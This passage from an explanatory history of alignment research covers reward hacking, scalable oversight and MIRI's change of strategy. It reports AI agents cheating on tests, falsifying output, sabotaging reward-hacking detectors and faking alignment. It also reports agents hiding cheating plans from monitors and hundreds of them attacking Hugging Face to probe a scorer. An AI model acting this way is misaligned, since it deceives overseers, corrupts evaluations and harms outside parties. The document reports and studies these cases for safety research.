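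Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An honest solution could not pass, which left little doubt that a model that passed had cheated. In one version, GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time. Stricter instructions could reduce the cheating sharply, so these rates depend on the setting as well as the model.

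In November 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests could become more likely to misbehave in other ways. The team gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on such tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that the team knew to be exploitable. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave more on other tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When Anthropic then asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

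Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, training on insecure code did little harm if the user had asked for the code for a security class. In both cases, what the model learned about itself apparently depended on whether its behaviour was permitted. Anthropic said it had started using such instructions in training Claude.

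The study shows that reward hacking can cause broader misalignment, but is weaker evidence about how often this happens. The team chose environments it knew were easy to exploit and, in the main experiment, told the model about the exploits beforehand.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026 cheating was interfering with attempts to measure what models could do. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies the task forbids. METR (2026) detected this more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely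 on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But this estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and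 the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI's system card for the model acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). METR found this partly reassuring because if OpenAI's monitoring catches open cheating and the company reports it, the same monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, at least while models misbehave this openly.

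### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the test, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

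METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of the motive. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and reject it if they had cheated. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort. METR concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer and less at stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that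 worried the agents, and the answers they already had would have passed.

Leike and colleagues had called the known examples of tampering contrived, but this one was not. The agents tried to mislead the scorer and alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified output, though only on a small scale. This partly supports the MIRI agenda's warning that capable agents will pursue the measurement instead of the task, but Soares and Fallenstein expected such agents to deceive their programmers, and these agents mostly tried to deceive a program. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

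The agents were also taking a test, so a high score could not bring them reward in the technical sense. Most likely, training had often rewarded them for satisfying an automated scorer, and they kept trying to do so during the test. The investigation covered only one week in July and did not examine the training. The investigators also had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

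### Which remedies worked

*Concrete Problems* suggested reward pretraining, which means training the reward function in advance and then freezing it so that the agent can't influence it. Ibarz and colleagues tested this idea directly with their frozen models, which failed badly in three of the nine games. Amodei and colleagues had foreseen this weakness, which arises because a frozen reward function can't learn from the agent's later behaviour.

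*Online feedback*, which the 2018 agenda recommends, has the best record. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, a rater could mark exploitative play as bad once it became common. The score sometimes dropped for a while, but persistent hacking did not occur. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If developers train a fresh reward model for each of $k$ equal stages, the final score is

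$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a total distance of 7.4, over-optimising a single reward model wipes out the whole gain and returns the score to about 0. Replacing the model once, halfway through, adds $0.5 \times 7.4 \times \ln 2 \approx 2.6$. This assumes that each new model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, which nobody had checked. Many developers collect feedback in rounds, and Anthropic was updating its reward models about once a week in 2022. The method depends on raters noticing the exploit, so it helps little with answers they cannot judge.

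Amodei and colleagues also suggested combining several rewards, for example by taking the lowest. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues used groups of reward models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment and found much less over-optimisation. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models in a group often make the same errors.

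Reward capping has a more limited use. Amodei and colleagues expected it to prevent extreme strategies with very large rewards, but not to stop a robot from closing its eyes. In 2025 Jiayi Fu and colleagues found that limiting the range of a reward model's scores reduced over-optimisation. A cap does little to prevent cheating on code, because a test that a program either passes or fails already has a maximum reward of one, and cheating earns all of it. The boat could also have reached a cap set at the score of a good human player by going round in circles for long enough.

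The most ambitious proposal was an adversarial reward function, a second agent that would look for cases where the first earned a high reward for behaviour people would consider bad. Amodei and colleagues thought the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checked. In Baker's study, GPT-4o was good at finding cheating by a stronger model, but only because it could read that model's reasoning. When the team used GPT-4o in training to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the stronger model eventually learned to leave the plan out and kept cheating. This gives developers a good reason to use such monitors to detect cheating but not to train models. METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning among the company's good practices.

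*Trip wires* are deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. Developers now use them widely in testing, and Zhong's impossible programming tasks are one example. The impossible tasks in the July test accidentally worked in much the same way. The original proposal also called for stopping agents as soon as they started cheating, which nobody did in that test. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR says that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may only have learned to avoid detection.

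## Overseeing work that people cannot easily judge

Collecting feedback throughout training has the best record against reward hacking, but it relies on raters recognising bad work. *Concrete Problems* treats this mainly as a problem of time, since a careful evaluation can take hours. Two years later, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that no unaided person could evaluate reliably, however long they spent.

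### Rewards on a fraction of episodes

Ideally, the cleaning robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody will do that after every training run, so developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues point out that these signals miss some of what the user cares about, which makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

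"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. Those episodes can be chosen at random, or the agent can ask to see the reward where it would learn the most. An agent that ignored the episodes without a visible reward would learn very slowly. The aim is to use them to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

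The agent has to find proxies for the reward and learn when to trust them. Suppose a full inspection of an office takes three hours, and asking the user "is the room clean?" takes ten seconds. Inspecting after each of 10,000 episodes would take 30,000 hours. Inspecting after only 100 of them and asking the question after another 1,000 would take about 303 hours, and the robot could check for visible dirt the rest of the time. Amodei and colleagues also expect the robot to become more open, because if it hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction stops predicting the real reward and the robot loses a useful source of quick feedback. This works only if the inspections include looking under the rug.

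"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes. The 2017 experiments on human preferences were a more ambitious version of this, in which a reward model supplied the missing feedback. But semi-supervised learning can only extend good evaluations to more episodes, so it still needs someone who can provide them.

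### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives examples of things that people cannot evaluate unaided, including machine code, a large corporate network and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Its main illustration is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read a whole novel to give one piece of feedback, and training might need thousands. With recursive reward modeling, it would go like this:

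1. The user trains helper agents on narrow jobs. One summarises plots, another checks grammar, and others report on the characters or the flow of the prose. The user can judge this work directly.
2. A new agent writes a novel.
3. The helpers report on the novel, and the user rates it with the help of their reports.
4. These ratings train a reward model for novels, which in turn trains the author.
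5. For a harder task, the user repeats the process with more capable helpers, whose own training relied on helpers like these.

Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. That is plausible for the novel, because a plot summary is much shorter than the book and covers only one aspect of it, and most educated people could write one. The user also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no helper checks whether the novel copies existing books, the agent writing it may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a division and another to look for gaps in it.

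Rohin Shah was somewhat sceptical in the Alignment Newsletter in 2018. He noted that the helpers' tasks usually differ in kind from the main task, so the method seemed less recursive to him than related methods. He also noted that it needs quick results, whereas an agent that teaches maths to children might take months to produce a single outcome to evaluate.

Leike and colleagues compare the method to logical formulas with alternating quantifiers. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for some behaviour $x$ that the user approves of, which corresponds to $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$, or "there is an $x$ that passes". With a helper, this becomes

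$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

One agent proposes a plan $x$, and the helper responds with the worst weakness $y$ it can find. For example, the plan might be to move a hospital's records to a new system over a weekend, and the weakness might be that the pharmacy needs the records on Saturday. The user then judges whether the plan survives the objection. A plan that survives the strongest objection survives all of them, so this one judgment tests the claim "for all $y$, plan $x$ survives $y$". Each further level of helpers adds another quantifier. Mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with finitely many quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues think the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. In practice, though, the test covers only the objections the helper managed to find.

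They leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. As an illustration, suppose each level introduces errors in 2 per cent of judgements and also passes on some multiple $c$ of the previous level's error rate, so that $e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + 2$:

| Effect on earlier errors | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved ($c = 0.5$) | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Passed on unchanged ($c = 1$) | 2% | 6% | 12% |
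| Made worse ($c = 1.5$) | 2% | 9.5% | 42% |

If each level halves the errors it inherits, the error rate never exceeds 4 per cent, however many levels there are, but the user soon loses control if each level makes them worse. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep the factor $c$ low by using groups of helpers or training helpers to look for each other's mistakes.

### Amplification and debate

Two other methods from 2018 use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current agent answer those, and the person combines the answers. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark (an example from Leike and colleagues), a person might ask for the country's population, how many pineapples the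 average Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. The agent is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the trained agent can help with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. The agent learned nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers. Learning to split up the questions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the answers directly took tens of millions. But a hard-coded program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiment gave no evidence that people can divide up real problems this way.

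*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents answer a question and then argue against each other, taking turns to make short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth.

A dispute about prime numbers illustrates how a judge might settle questions far too hard to answer alone. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499, and Bob disagrees. Alice then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half he chose, and after about twenty rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to add up figures and check whether that one number is prime.

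Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's answer can solve problems in the class NP. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, because neither people nor trained networks play perfectly.

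Their experiment was much simpler. Two agents that could see a whole handwritten digit took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, each trying to make it choose a different digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The agents could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment left out the hardest part of the problem.

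| Method | Role of the AI helpers | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | Help to evaluate finished work | Judges the result |
| Iterated amplification | Answer parts of the question | Splits the question and combines the answers |
| Debate | Argue for competing answers | Picks the winner |

Readers were unsure how much of recursive reward modeling was new. *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the DeepMind paper on LessWrong. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the paper's agenda was just a subset of Christiano's, since an earlier post by Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. While developing the idea, his team had thought of amplification as something quite different, imitating an expert's reasoning step by step. By the time he replied, "amplification" seemed to cover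 so much that he could not easily say what it excluded.

Christiano defined iterated amplification as any procedure that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by letting it work with copies of itself, and training a faster agent to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fits that definition, but he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He did not count debate as an instance, though he and Irving expected amplification and debate to either both work or both fail. The 2018 agenda's contribution here was therefore less the recursion than the choice to have people judge results instead of supervising the reasoning behind them.

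Dai also objected that all of this assumes the human user is safe. People judge well only in familiar circumstances, and a powerful agent could change those circumstances. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the paper's scope.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), by an OpenAI team that included Leike and Christiano, applied these ideas to novels. A program cut each book into short sections. GPT-3 summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. Raters compared each summary only with the text it was based on, so they did not have to read the whole book, which would have made each piece of feedback cost over 50 times as much.

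For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

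The test also gave some evidence about accumulating errors. Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the individual steps did, and training on every level of the process was no better than training on just the first part of each book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater working one level up would have seen only the summary and had no reason to doubt it. The method would also lose a detail that looks trivial in chapter two but solves the mystery in chapter thirty. Wu and colleagues did not use helpers that looked for mistakes, so their results do not rule out the self-correcting version that Leike and colleagues had in mind.

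### Critiques written by models

A helper can also point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise short summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story takes place in a video game.

Raters who could see eight model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. They criticised 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help, and gave lower ratings. To test whether raters were just accepting bogus criticisms, Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with deliberately hidden flaws. Raters found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with help. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73 per cent without help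 and 71 per cent with it).

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flaws in answers with how well it could explain them. They selected the best of several answers, once by the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each was flawed and once by whether its critiques exposed a serious problem. The yes-or-no judgement did better, and they found no clear sign that the gap closed in larger models. A model may therefore detect problems that its critiques leave out, like the system in the vault that represents the theft internally but does not report it.

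McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved on to real programming work. The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, as did the weak-to-strong experiments described below. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least some of the time. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found a real bug. McAleese and colleagues used the contractors' ratings of critiques to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code.

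CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code on their own. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

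This is probably the best evidence that AI assistance can improve the human feedback used to train a commercial model. The method depends on the critic and the person making different mistakes, because a bug that both miss stays in the training data with a good rating.

### Debates before weaker judges

Debate needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, so researchers gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read and asked multiple-choice questions about it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When Julian Michael and colleagues tried this with human experts in 2023, the judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a summary of this work, says that many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because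 the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent with no help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing, without further training. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which is the opposite of what one would expect if persuasion mostly helped the side arguing for the wrong answer.

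Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind got weaker results on a wider set of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again did better than consultancy, but they consider consultancy an easy baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They did not find a clear advantage over a judge answering alone, which would have been stronger evidence. They remained optimistic, partly because their debaters had no special training.

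Most people who use an AI system are in the position of a judge in a consultancy, with one model giving one answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models persuaded unsure people of false claims as easily as of true ones. The models were less successful with false claims when people were already confident of the truth. That confidence offers limited protection, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. In a debate, an opponent could at least try to expose a false claim.

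### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could win by making an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find. They called this an obfuscated argument. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and Alice will look honest.

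Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she doesn't need to be smarter than Bob. The judge could settle this example by learning the quick test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The 2018 result on PSPACE did not address the problem because it gave both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with far more. This works if the honest debater can write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step.

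*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. In the example, he can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, which implies that about one of them is false. To beat him, Alice has to identify a claim whose probability is clearly wrong, which she can't do unless she can tell the false claim from the others.

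The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the parts shift slightly. Alice's argument is not stable, because a single false claim invalidates it. An honest debater who divided a true claim into 1,000 parts in the same way would face the same doubts. Honest debaters therefore need stable arguments, and it isn't known how many important questions have them. The result is also theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether trained models would learn to play this way.

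### Weak supervisors and strong students

Another possibility is that a capable model doesn't need accurate supervision, because it can work out what its supervisor meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labelled examples, mistakes included, and a much stronger model trained on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

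$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's score}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 75 per cent, and the same student trained on correct labels would get 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90 per cent.

The student models consistently did better than the weaker models that supervised them. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024). Burns and colleagues got close to GPT-3.5's level by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the supervisor's labels. But when the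 task was to predict the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, training on the supervisor's labels alone recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's full ability. That task is the closest to actual alignment work, and they concluded that human feedback might scale poorly to superhuman models without further advances.

The comparison with people supervising a superhuman model is imperfect. A very capable model might be good at predicting human mistakes, and could learn to reproduce them along with the correct labels. GPT-4 had also learned about many of these tasks from human text, so the weak labels may have only brought out abilities it already had.

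In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tried to get something past the other, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger than its original overseer, allowing for intermediate models that each supervise the next:

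| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent would score about 9 per cent. The overseer did far better than that in Debate but gained little or no advantage from the other three games. These figures come from curves fitted to simplified games, so they are better evidence of which arrangements help than of the actual chance of failure.

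*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a more cautious approach for use after training. It combines older methods for making agents act conservatively with a statistical technique that uses past data to set limits, and provides formal guarantees for agents that take many steps.

### Feedback from AI systems

Developers began letting AI systems supply feedback while these questions were still open. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method based on a short list of written principles. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers according to one of the principles and rewrites them, then is trained on the improved versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, so people no longer have to label harmful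 answers, though in Bai's tests they still compared answers for helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it was also less evasive.

In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise text using AI feedback and another using human feedback. People compared each model's summaries with those of a baseline that had only learned to imitate example summaries. They preferred the model trained on AI feedback 71 per cent of the time and the model trained on human feedback 73 per cent of the time. The two models did equally well when compared with each other.

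AI feedback is now a normal part of training. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had used its V3 model's votes on its own answers as feedback where no automatic check existed. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and said Claude uses it to produce training examples and rank possible responses.

AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is cheap enough to cover far more answers than people could read. But the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could often recognise their own text and tended to rate it more highly. Constitutional AI also does less than Leike and colleagues had proposed, because it mostly replaces the human judge, whereas in recursive reward modeling the helpers give a person better information and the person still decides.

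### Is evaluation easier than production?

Most of these methods depend on judging work being easier than doing it, and the evidence supports this for many ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues collected comparisons between summaries three times as fast as they collected summaries written by people. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one, and a computer can check a formal proof much faster than anyone can find it.

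The assumption is weakest when the work must be free of flaws. A programmer can insert a backdoor with one line, but a reviewer has to consider every line to rule one out. In the CriticGPT study, experienced programmers with nearly an hour per example still missed many bugs. Evaluation is also hard when results take years to appear, as with an economic policy. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation when an answer is a bare yes or no, but this does not help if the explanation is an obfuscated argument.

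Training can also make evaluation harder. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with human-style feedback on reading comprehension and programming questions, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The models got better at convincing people, but not at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. A typical piece of work may therefore be easier to evaluate than to produce, while work that a model has optimised to pass the evaluation may still be hard to judge. Recursive reward modeling needs evaluation to be easier than production for this optimised work.

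### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research is one of the tasks that developers most want to delegate. In 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 Burns and colleagues' problem of how to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents could run experiments, share findings and submit ideas to a server, which reported the share of the gap recovered. Two human researchers had spent a week on the most promising published methods and recovered 23 per cent. The agents recovered 97 per cent after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000.

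The result is impressive, but Anthropic had picked a problem that suited the agents unusually well. A program could score every idea, so nobody had to judge the quality of the research. The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on a new set of maths problems but only 47 per cent on coding. When Anthropic tried the method in training Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it made no statistically significant difference. People had also given each agent a different starting direction, because otherwise the agents soon settled on similar ideas.

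Some of the agents cheated too. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the strong model use that answer instead of learning from the weak supervisor. Another ran code against the tests to find the right answers. The researchers detected and excluded these cases.

Soares and Fallenstein had argued against delegating problems that people could not yet state precisely. This experiment does not contradict them, because Anthropic supplied an exact measure of success. There is no such measure for a better definition of corrigibility, or for a reason to trust a model that recognises when it is being tested. People would have to judge the agents' work on those problems by reading it, with help from AI critics and debaters that may make the same mistakes as the agents.

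## What happened to the research programmes

By the time Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to work on alignment, most of the people behind the three agendas had moved on. MIRI had given up most of its alignment research, for reasons that had little to do with lack of money. *Concrete Problems* was written by people who had since gone to rival companies, a university and a government institute. Leike had changed employers twice.

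### MIRI's unpublished research

The first programme to end was MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda, on which MIRI had planned to spend half its research time. By the end of 2017, three of its four authors had left MIRI or gone on leave, including the lead author, Jessica Taylor. When MIRI listed its past strategies in 2024, it included agent foundations and work that began in 2017, but not this agenda. Because so few people were available to work on the agenda's eight problems, its end is poor evidence about whether they were tractable.

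*2018 Update* (Soares 2018) announced that MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI systems, one as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Soares thought that an advanced system built this way would be too opaque to align. Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the main ideas, and the team tested them by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations in parallel.

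Soares called the aim of both programmes "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides? The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. By this standard logical induction was a success, since a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Outsiders would find such progress hard to check, and Soares admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

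MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that some alignment results might help people build dangerous systems sooner, since they could resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Others would be safe to publish because they would resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, making its calculations more trustworthy but no faster. It was very hard to tell in advance which kind a result would be. Researchers also said they could think more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected the policy to make recruitment harder, reduce useful criticism from outside and leave donors unable to see what they were paying for.

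Two years later he reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the reason was that he thought the field was working to a deadline and this research was moving too slowly to meet it. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or began something new. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and didn't hold a winter fundraiser.

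This line of research stopped for lack of results. But how many results MIRI considered enough depended on when it expected human-level AI to arrive, and someone who expected it in fifty years might have continued the work.

### From research to policy

Work on agent foundations continued after the 2020 announcement. MIRI singled out two examples from that year's public work: infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Over the next two years the agent-foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

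In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than the leaders had predicted. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, though one estimated 52.

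Yudkowsky and Soares went further. They believed that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted, rather than attempt it at their present level of ability. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the strategy update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

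The agent-foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had grown pessimistic that such work would give significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. Shortage of time can't have been the only reason. When a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop research that could benefit from the extra time, Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

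At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt.

### Too hard, or the wrong problems?

MIRI says it chose the right problems, but they proved too hard to solve in the time available. It also thinks that most other alignment researchers either work on other problems or assume that the central difficulties won't arise, so their progress does little to reassure it.

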